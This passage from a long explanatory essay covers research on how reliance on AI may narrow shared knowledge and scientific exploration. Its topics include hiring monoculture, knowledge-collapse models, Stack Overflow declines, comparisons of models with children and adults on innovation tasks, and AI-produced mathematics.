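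Employers can lose as well. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. To use invented numbers, suppose two firms hire in random order from a pool with one outstanding candidate. A firm that relies on its own interviewers chooses this candidate half the time, if the candidate is still available. If the first firm uses a screening tool instead, it chooses the candidate 60% of the time. But when it misses the candidate, a second firm with the same tool starts from the same faulty ranking and succeeds only 30% of the time. The chance that either firm hires the candidate is therefore 72% with the shared tool, compared with 75% when both rely on their own interviewers.

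| | Firm A hires the candidate | Firm B hires the candidate | Either firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both rely on interviewers | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only A uses the tool | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Both use the tool | 36% | 36% | 72% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the tool, whatever its rival does. If both use it, however, they do worse than if neither did. Their combined result would be best if only one used it, but the other would then have a reason to buy it too.

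Measuring this danger takes different data from measuring shared style, because two models can write very differently and still reject the same applicants, or write near-identical cover letters and disagree about whom to hire. Researchers would have to compare how often every employer rejects the same person with how often that would happen if the errors were independent. As with the thousand voters who copied one model, tests of a single recommendation can't reveal the problem. An auditor could approve the tool at each of the ten employers after finding it more accurate than the interviewers it replaced.

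## How shared knowledge can shrink when people ask models instead of each other

People who work out an answer for themselves often leave something others can use, such as a forum post or a correction to an encyclopedia, but people who ask a chatbot usually don't. If enough people rely on chatbots, a community may come to know less even though each member gets good answers. Researchers call this knowledge collapse. It differs from model collapse, which concerns what AI models can reproduce.

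### Peterson's model of cheap, typical answers

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members choose between two ways of learning. A bell-shaped distribution represents the truth, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional learning samples the whole distribution. Learning with AI costs less but samples a version without the tails. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent samples members contributed.

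In Peterson's simulation, public knowledge came to match the truth when AI was no cheaper than traditional learning. With his default settings, a 20% discount on AI left public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. That figure depends on settings he chose, so it doesn't predict how much knowledge a real community would lose.

This can happen even when the AI's answers are true. In an example from Peterson, reported by The Decoder, someone asks what causes inflation and the AI answers "monetary policy", which is reasonable but incomplete. People in the simulation can still pay for rare knowledge if they think it worthwhile, but Peterson expects it to seem less worthwhile as public knowledge narrows. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds the political concern that the knowledge people can easily reach also influences which issues they consider important.

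### How good advice can erode general knowledge

In Peterson's account, AI does harm because its answers leave out rare views. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) that shared knowledge could shrink even if AI gave people extremely accurate advice.

In this theory, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk an investor can bear and when she will need the money.

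Learning produces both kinds of knowledge at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she explains the fix on a public forum, she also adds a little to programmers' shared knowledge. But she does the work to fix her system. Her contribution to shared knowledge mostly benefits other people, so it hardly affects how hard she works.

In the simplest version of the theory, with scaling constants left out, three equations describe this:

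payoff = G(X) · G(Y) − e^α/α

Y = Y₀ + e + A

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D

X is the precision of a person's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of her context-specific knowledge. Precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error. G converts a precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. The person's effort is e, and α determines how steeply the burden of effort rises. Y₀ is what she knows about her situation without any effort, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. E is the total effort of the community. X′ is the precision of general knowledge in the next period, and D measures how much the world changes in the meantime.

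General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. If X is 5 and D is 0.1, one period without learning reduces X to 3.3, and a second reduces it to 2.5.

Effort is worth more when general knowledge is good, because the payoff multiplies the two chances. Better AI advice makes effort worth less, because someone who already has a 95% chance of judging her situation correctly gains little by studying it further. When everybody studies less as a result, the next generation inherits less general knowledge. This makes their own effort worth less too, so they study even less.

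### Why better AI can leave people worse off

The following table shows where this process ends for one set of invented values (α = 2, Y₀ = 1, D = 0.1 and E = 10e).

| Precision of AI advice (A) | Effort, compared with no AI | Chance that general knowledge is right | Chance that context-specific knowledge is right | Long-run payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 94% | 72% | 0.66 |
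| 1 | 46% | 89% | 85% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 11% | 75% | 96% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 58% | 99% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.07% | 26% | 99.9% | 0.26 |

An AI with a precision of 10 would at first raise its users' payoff from 0.66 to 0.94, because they would still have the old stock of general knowledge. The payoff would then gradually fall to 0.26, even though each person would be making the best choice available given the knowledge they inherited.

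Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model, given a mild condition on Y₀. As AI becomes more accurate, the long-run payoff rises up to some level of accuracy (possibly zero), then falls, approaching zero as accuracy increases without limit.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. An AI that tells a patient which drug to take seems to supply both kinds, and the drug works whether or not the patient understands it. In the basic version of the theory, AI supplies only the context-specific part, so the theory fits an AI that makes the whole decision less well than one whose advice people must still judge and apply.

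### When knowledge can collapse completely

General knowledge declines gradually in the table. Whether it can collapse suddenly and completely depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to their reward for learning. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. In the equations, elasticity equals 1/(α − 1). The table uses α = 2, so its elasticity is 1.

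If elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same long-run level. If elasticity is above 4, a community can settle at either a high level of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above a critical level. More accurate AI raises that critical level and lowers the high one. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high level no longer exists and every community ends up with no general knowledge.

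The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge. Suppose general knowledge falls to a quarter of an already low level. Maintaining it then takes a sixteenth of the effort, while the reward for effort halves. With an elasticity of 3, people reduce their effort to an eighth, which is more than enough to maintain knowledge, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they reduce it to a thirty-second, and knowledge keeps falling. Other assumptions would give a different number. For example, if public contributions fell with the square of effort, an elasticity above 2 would be enough for collapse.

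### The proposal to make AI advice less accurate

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in their model, a regulator could make people better off by adding random noise to AI advice. In the example above, noise with a variance of 0.4 would cut the precision from 10 to 2. If a community's general knowledge had already fallen below the critical level, the regulator would first have to suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then permanently limit the accuracy of the advice. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats this proposal and adds that other ways of reducing people's reliance on AI may also work.

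The right limit on accuracy would be hard to set. Complete collapse is possible only when α is between 1 and 1.25. In that range, the best accuracy for very large communities is 1/α times the accuracy that causes complete collapse, which is at least 80% of it. A regulator who set the limit 25% too high could therefore cause the collapse.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, an appraisal of the theory, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) also doubt that the proposal is politically feasible. No company has an incentive to make its product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in a cap, though individual professions could adopt limits. Patients and investors would also get worse advice now for the sake of people who come later. Kallel and El Louadi prefer the theory's other remedy, better pooling of what people learn, for instance through public forums and open repositories.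 Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling always makes people better off in their model.

### One AI for everyone or many local ones

Pooling can also go wrong if a single AI does it for everyone. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts with people who each have a rough estimate of some fact and repeatedly adjust it towards the views of the people they listen to. The best possible consensus would be the average of all the original estimates, but people listen mostly to their own group. If two-thirds of people belong to the majority, and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups, the majority's estimates get about 78% of the influence on the final consensus instead of 67%.

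Next, they add an AI that learns from everyone's current views and gives everyone the same answer:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

Here a(t) is the AI's answer at time t, m(t) is a weighted average of people's views, and ρ determines how slowly the AI updates. People move part of the way towards the AI's answer, and the AI learns from their updated views. In the example, if the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes the final consensus worse. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separate, and the proof assumes people rely little on the AI.

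Fast updating makes these problems worse because the AI relearns opinions it has just influenced. When updating is so fast that ρ falls below a certain value, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus at every level of segregation and AI use. The proof covers a wide range of segregation levels, which in the example has to include societies where links within a group are more than 40 times as likely as links between groups.

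The alternative is a separate AI for each topic, trained on the group with first-hand knowledge of it. In this model, such local systems always do better than having no AI, and replacing them with a single global system always makes people's knowledge of at least one topic worse. Part of the local systems' advantage comes from how the paper defines the global one, which has to weight the groups the same way on every topic. A real language model may learn to give more weight to nurses on nursing questions, which would give it some of the benefits of a local system.

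### What has happened on Stack Overflow

These proofs don't establish that general knowledge is actually shrinking. To show that, researchers would need evidence that AI users learn less and share less, that the shared stock of knowledge shrinks as a result, and that people then make worse decisions. Kallel and El Louadi found evidence for some of these steps in particular settings, but they found no study that observed the whole process in a society.

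The most detailed evidence about sharing comes from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell by about 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 25,566 in December 2024. It describes AI as accelerating the decline, not as its only cause, and cites the forum owner's having laid off 28% of its staff by October 2023. But that was eleven months after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show that the decline began before ChatGPT.

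Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs got a better estimate of ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They found that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25%, relative to these comparisons, in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the largest drops were in posts about the most widely used programming languages, which suggests that people were taking common questions to ChatGPT.

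The kinds of posts the forum lost matter more than how many it lost. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examines questions from 2020 to 2025 and finds the decline concentrated in easier topics and in topics that already had many posts. Peterson's simulation would lead one to expect the reverse, with rare material shrinking more than common material. The finding also suggests that Acemoglu and colleagues overstate the damage by treating every unit of effort as equally informative, since the hundredth question about sorting a list adds almost nothing to general knowledge.

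The people who answer questions may be a bigger concern. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) separates "consumers", who mainly asked questions before ChatGPT, from "producers", who mainly answered them. Producers answered far fewer questions after its release. Consumers asked less and, on average, answered more, but many of the less active answerers among them had left:

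| Consumers who answered questions | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Before and after ChatGPT's release | 2,802 |
| Only before | 4,506 |
| Only after | 611 |

The number of consumers who answered questions fell from 7,308 to 3,413. Some of this drop is normal, since any fixed group of forum users shrinks over time. But a forum that loses occasional contributors may later run short of experts.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) finds that posts in Reddit communities where people ask the kind of questions a chatbot can answer directly fell by at most 3.4%, if at all, relative to other communities. That rules out a drop like Stack Overflow's, and also the 8.3% drop that other researchers had reported for advice communities on Reddit.

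But the main comparison ends before the summer of 2023, when many communities restricted posting in protest at what Reddit charged for access to its data. The measured gap jumped to about 40% in favour of the informational communities, then drifted back towards zero by the end of 2025. These swings make it hard to isolate any later effect of AI.

Falling activity on a forum also doesn't prove that people share less overall. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats or company wikis, where researchers can't count them. Outsiders can't use those discussions either, so the move still reduces public knowledge, even if the programmers learn just as much.

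### Wikipedia and experiments on learning

The evidence from Wikipedia is similar but more limited. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and others (2025), who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also co-wrote that study, so it is not independent support for their theory. A drop in reading matters less than a drop in writing because the articles remain available, but fewer readers now could mean fewer editors later.

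Kallel and El Louadi discuss an experiment in which Kosmyna and others (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with or without a language model. Those who used the model had weaker measured brain connectivity, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it.

Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence. The study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means impaired thinking. People also unsurprisingly struggle to quote text that a machine wrote for them, and this doesn't show how much they learned about the subject.

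Workplace experiments have produced more encouraging results. Customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, and the less experienced ones gained most. In another experiment, professionals wrote faster and better with AI. We can't tell from either result whether the workers contributed more or less to what others know. If they used the time saved to solve harder problems and publish the solutions, shared knowledge could grow.

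Relying on AI may also erode people's ability to learn for themselves, as it can in a simulation by Collins and others (2026) that Le describes. One way out of Rogers' paradox is for people to investigate for themselves when the AI's answer turns out to be wrong, but this would work less well if they no longer knew how.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that a community that relied on accurate AI could keep all its true beliefs while fewer and fewer members knew the reasons for them. Tests of factual knowledge would not detect this loss of understanding, but it would matter when someone had to decide whether an answer still held in new circumstances.

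### Whether people would keep learning anyway

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, and it probably varies between occupations. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licensing rules, legal liability, reputation and interest in the work itself. They think collapse is more likely where people learn only to finish a task and nobody checks their effort.

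Low elasticity alone doesn't protect general knowledge, though. Elasticity was only 1 in the table above, and people still gave up nearly all their effort when AI became accurate enough. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it where learning is more "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training. In the theory, however, the amount that remains can be very small. General knowledge is much better protected when people make some minimum effort regardless of AI.

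The literary scholar Hollis Robbins suggests that older experts might supply such a minimum. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, she objects that Acemoglu and colleagues treat everyone as identical learners who live for one period. Anthropologists have found that people past childbearing age make up a large share of every human population studied, and that they help younger relatives survive with knowledge gained over decades. Robbins argues that senior experts likewise maintain and pass on knowledge for reasons that AI advice doesn't remove, and that even a few of them would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

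The equations support her more strongly than this suggests. Suppose a small group always adds to general knowledge at about a twentieth of the whole community's rate before AI. With AI advice at a precision of 10, the chance that general knowledge is right then settles at 67% instead of 26%. The long-run payoff is 0.67, about the same as without AI. A small group can make this much difference because a small stock of knowledge takes little effort to maintain.

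But Robbins's experts became experts by doing ordinary work when they were young. If AI now does much of that work, the next generation may produce fewer experts, and their contribution would shrink after a few decades. Robbins points out that the paper cites research by Enrique Ide, who argues that automating entry-level tasks makes it harder for experienced workers to pass practical skills on to novices. Robbins's proposal to pay senior practitioners to check and correct AI output would help only as long as there were new people to train for the job.

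AI could also add to general knowledge directly. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI can also help people turn a private solution into public documentation. They say the theory assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, which is true only of its basic version. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady supply of knowledge from AI, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. If AI's contribution grew fast enough as its advice improved, general knowledge might not decline at all.

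In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics feared much the same from print and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this history should make people less confident about new predictions of decline. But they add that older tools mostly stored and transmitted what people had worked out, whereas AI can replace the reasoning.

They propose settling the question by following teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and measuring how much each contributes to public knowledge. They think people who stop contributing altogether matter more for collapse than people who contribute less, so researchers would need to distinguish the two groups. Finding that public contributions did not fall, after accounting for discussions that had moved elsewhere, would undermine the theory. So would finding that people used the time they saved to produce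 more knowledge for others.

Kallel and El Louadi also propose checking whether AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines. This would not test the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues as written, because in their equations the precision of the advice stays constant while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. Researchers would also have to test how well people make decisions with AI advice.

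## Whether models that imitate weaken discovery

If language models could make discoveries, they might replace some of what people stop contributing to shared knowledge. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave the main argument that training on text and images isn't enough for discovery, and tested it by comparing models with children. Since then, models have caught up with adults on some of these tests and have solved mathematical problems on which people had made little progress for a decade or more. Whether scientists collectively discover less when they rely on AI is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

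### The argument from imitation

Yiu and colleagues distinguish imitation, which passes knowledge and skills from one person to another, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation spares people from discovering everything for themselves, but somebody has to make each discovery first. As Farrell and colleagues later wrote, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." If everyone only imitated, a culture's knowledge would go out of date, as it does among the copiers in Rogers' paradox.

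Imitators can still produce something new in a limited sense. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues call this interpolation, because it stays within the range of what people already know. They think striking innovations require extrapolating beyond that range. Pre-training doesn't reward a model for checking text against the world, so they expect models to interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

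It is often hard to tell from an answer how it was produced. A pupil who gets an exam question right may understand the subject or may have memorized the lesson. Yiu and colleagues therefore propose using models to find out what imitation alone can achieve. If a model that has learned only from text can do a task, imitation is enough for that task.

This is a sensible way to study learning, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can reclassify a task as imitation once a model succeeds at it. The reasoning also applies only to models that learned from text alone. A model rewarded for correct solutions in post-training learns partly from whether its own attempts worked.

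### Finding new uses for familiar objects

In the first experiment, people and models had to choose an object for reaching a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options for the circle were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, whose round bottom could be traced; and a stove. In a second task, they had to choose which of the same objects went best with the compass. Random guessing would score 33% on either task.

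| | Chose the associated object when asked what "goes best" | Chose the object that would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults (30) | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 (42) | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest OpenAI model did much worse than chance at finding a substitute, as one would expect of a system that follows associations between words. But GPT-4 was already close to the children. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) points out that the gap between adults and children (10.5 points) was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4 (9.3 points), yet Yiu and colleagues did not conclude that children struggle with innovation.

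Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems of this kind, so that models could not have seen the answers, and added a second misleading object to each. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, it scored about 12 points below a group of 100 adults. When prompted to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than a point below the adults.

Choosing from four objects is fairly easy, but models do worse when they have to explain how the object would work. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks drawn from a set of 14,000. A good answer might be to open a sealed box with a key, because the key's tip is rigid and sharp. The models often picked a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Skill at logical reasoning didn't help much, and Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight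 model, found unusual uses better than the GPT-5 family did. However, an automated process that used a language model produced the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may describe other parts that would work.

### Learning how an unfamiliar machine works

Developmental psychologists have studied causal learning since 2000 with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Some machines need only one blicket, while others need two. Children can't look up the answer, because researchers invented both the machine and the word. Four-year-olds work it out by trying combinations. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children explored both kinds of machine about equally, averaging 12.4 actions on one and 12.5 on the other.

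Yiu and colleagues reported that language models given a description of the children's tests did not find the correct rules. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had more mixed results. In it, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM received a written account of two example machines and then of tests on a third. When the examples had shown both rules, the models identified the third machine's rule in five of six answers. They made more mistakes about which objects were blickets, and GPT-3 often named objects that belonged to the other machines. PaLM did worse when the examples left the rules open. This handful of answers from two old models was weak evidence for any general limit on what models can do.

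Later researchers let models choose their own tests. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that the models reliably recognized machines that needed one blicket but failed on those that needed two. Adults have the same bias, while young children are more open to either rule.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared adults with six models on a version with four objects. Gopnik is one of the authors. There are 32 possible explanations at the start, since each object may or may not be a blicket and either rule may apply. The researchers measured what a test taught in bits:

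information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test / explanations left after it)

Reducing 32 explanations to one takes 5 bits of information, so someone who halved the list with each test would need five. Machines that light up only when both of two blickets are on them are harder to figure out because they stay dark for 12 of the 16 possible combinations of objects. If such a machine stays dark with one object on it, the result rules out fewer than a third of the explanations and provides only about half a bit.

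| | Fully correct, one blicket enough | Fully correct, both needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

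GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the harder machines, and when it succeeded it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally remain below the "top" humans, but they define this group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. However, each model's 24 trials were the same six puzzles repeated four times, which makes them less informative than trials from 24 separate people. Blicket experiments are also common in the training text, and Yiu and colleagues had already found models citing the researchers' own articles as the source of an answer.

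The same study contains good evidence that contact with the world matters for people. On the harder machines, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. Only 12% succeeded in a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. GPT-3 and PaLM had only read about tests, but GPT-5, like the first group, could choose a test and see the result, which gives a model more to work with than its training text.

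ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability at greater length. Players get an unfamiliar game with no instructions and must discover its rules and goal by acting. People can solve all the games, while the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. These games are simulations, so a high score doesn't meet Gopnik's demand for a system that explores the external world, but it does make it hard to argue that models can't learn from their own experiments.

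### What models have discovered in mathematics

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that many of AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come on problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved one of his conjectures, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5, to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture.

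On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems, which it said had seen little or no progress for at least a decade. An early version of Astra produced the arguments. People then used the model to write the papers and translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness but declined to claim human authorship of the arguments, as Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* (2026) reports.

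The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, cautions that a Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which might differ from the claim in the paper. He also cautions that the $2,000 OpenAI gives as the approximate cost of finding the ten solutions covers only the successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI says the company also tried other major problems and failed. Mowshowitz adds that two older models later proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats. For some problems, then, the main obstacle may have been that nobody had asked a model, although knowing that a problem has a solution is a considerable hint.

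In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure AI systems' success rates under controlled conditions. They were responding to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had complained that companies announce successes without reporting failures, costs or the amount of human help. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from the 652 on his list that were still open in August. Five AI systems each had up to $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, with no human guidance. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

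Announcements overstate what models can do because they leave out the failures. The benchmark understates it, because it included only open problems and so excluded any that AI had already solved. Two solutions out of 68 is a low rate, but specialists had solved none of these problems, and a system that could only repeat known results would have scored zero.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians still have to evaluate the unchecked papers. Even if many of those are wrong, the checked ones add to the evidence that models can produce new mathematics.

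### Why an enzyme fits the theory better than a theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

People who call models cultural technologies would expect disputes like this one, because they think that a model obscures whose work it draws on and that its developer benefits if the work looks like the machine's own. If the Copenhagen group is right, its members did the part that Yiu and colleagues say requires contact with the world, and Claude passed the findings on. Even then, Claude might have supplied a step that the group had missed, and outsiders would need records of the conversations and of Anthropic's own work to find out.

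The mathematical results are harder to explain with the theory. A proof is correct whoever produced it, and experts had looked for these proofs without success. A defender of the theory could reply that the models recombined published techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom treat this as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduced an answer already in the literature, while towards the other it combined known methods in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Their benchmark can't be used to determine where a given proof lies in this range.

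If all the successful proofs were recombinations of old methods, Yiu and colleagues could call them imitation, but they would have to give up the conclusion that imitation only passes on what people already know. Calling recombination imitation would also make much of mathematicians' work imitation, because they build new proofs largely from old methods.

A better reply is that mathematics is a special case because it doesn't depend on observing the external world. A program such as Lean can check a model's proof in seconds, without a laboratory. Yiu and colleagues based their argument on perceiving and acting in a changing world, but theorems don't change. On this reading, their claim is still open for biology, medicine and the social sciences, which depend on observation, but it no longer supports the general statement that models can't discover anything.

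James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, goes further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). He and his two co-authors, all working with Google, borrow the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a "cultural ratchet", in which human knowledge accumulates because each generation can build on the last without reconstructing everything. They describe language models as this ratchet "made computationally active". They cite their own finding that reasoning models simulate debates between different points of view, and that these debates account for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. If they are right, a cultural technology could produce new knowledge by the same process of argument that people use, whether or not that makes it an agent.

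### Whether science narrows when scientists use AI

Even if models can make discoveries, science as a whole could explore less. AI can change how scientists choose questions, check one another's results and decide what deserves further work.

The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Evans co-wrote. It covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and uses a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. But AI research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics and was followed by 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards questions that already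 have plenty of data.

The result is limited evidence about language models, because Hao and colleagues count several decades of machine learning as AI, and much of that work used specialized programs to analyze measurements. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably doesn't explain the whole career difference between scientists who use it and those who don't. The narrowing is small, and it was measured with embeddings, which can be sensitive to features other than topic. A narrower range isn't always a loss, since the questions with the most data could be the most fruitful.

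An example with invented numbers shows why the narrowing could still matter. Ten laboratories each choose one of two equally important questions to work on, one with plenty of data and one with little. Without AI, each laboratory has a 10% chance of answering its question. AI raises that chance to 30% for the question with plenty of data and doesn't change it for the other.

| | Chance the data-rich question is answered | Chance the data-poor question is answered | Expected number of answers |
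| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, five laboratories on each | 41% | 41% | 0.82 |
| AI, five laboratories on each | 83% | 41% | 1.24 |
| AI, all ten on the data-rich question | 97% | 0% | 0.97 |

A laboratory that gets credit for any success, even one that duplicates another's, has an incentive to switch to the data-rich question. If all ten switch, they answer more questions than they did without AI, but fewer than they would have if half had stayed, and they never answer the other question. The loss would be easy to miss because the total still rises.

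### Illusions of understanding

Scientists who rely on AI might not notice what they have stopped studying. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett examine proposals to use AI for reading the literature, standing in for human participants, analyzing data and reviewing papers. They argue that scientists who trust these tools may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do. Scientists may also believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test, and they may treat the tools as neutral, although the tools reflect the views of the people who built them and supplied their data.

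Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists would then produce more but understand less. Their article draws on research into how people overestimate their knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether scientists who use AI have these illusions. Researchers could test this by asking scientists to explain a result, or to list the hypotheses they had not examined, and comparing those who used AI with those who did not.

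Mathematics will be an early case to watch. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid without anyone knowing why the theorem is true, but mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use on other problems. They could gain that understanding by studying a machine's proof, as they do with a colleague's. OpenAI published the model's account of its reasoning for each of its ten August results, which should help. But 722 manuscripts are a lot to read at once, and people may have little reason to study a model's proof if they can use the model to get another theorem.

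AI could also widen research if scientists used it differently. Farrell and colleagues suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another, or using models to find gaps between fields that no single person would see. Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, agrees that models are a cultural technology and finds this exciting. Writing began as a record of speech, but it later made new forms possible, such as the scientific paper and the index. He expects models could similarly help people compare ways of thinking and invent new ones. He offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim the benefits will outweigh the harms.

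Underwood also gives a reason to keep independent people in charge of choosing what to study. He argues that if one group automated the panels that award research grants, the system would develop blind spots and need outside criticism. An AI could supply that criticism only if somebody else controlled it.

Given the evidence of 2026, the remaining danger is that models will change which questions scientists work on. Models can discover things, most clearly where a computer can check the answer, and this gives scientists a strong reason to choose such questions. Slow observation of the world then becomes less attractive, especially if the people who do it expect a model to get the credit. Even if Claude's contribution turns out to be real, the Copenhagen dispute matters because it may make the next group less willing to spend four years on an enzyme, or to tell anyone what it has found.

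## Who controls the models through which people reach culture and information

Newspapers whose articles supply a chatbot's answers, and scientists who fear that a model will get the credit for their findings, both depend on other people's systems to distribute the knowledge they produce. A company that owns a popular model can profit from that knowledge without paying its producers much. It can also decide how the model answers questions about contested subjects, and if people have few other models to turn to, that decision affects nearly everyone at once. These kinds of power don't always go together. A company could pay every author generously and still slant its model's answers, and a slanted chatbot does little harm if nobody uses it.

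### How AI answers reduce visits to publishers

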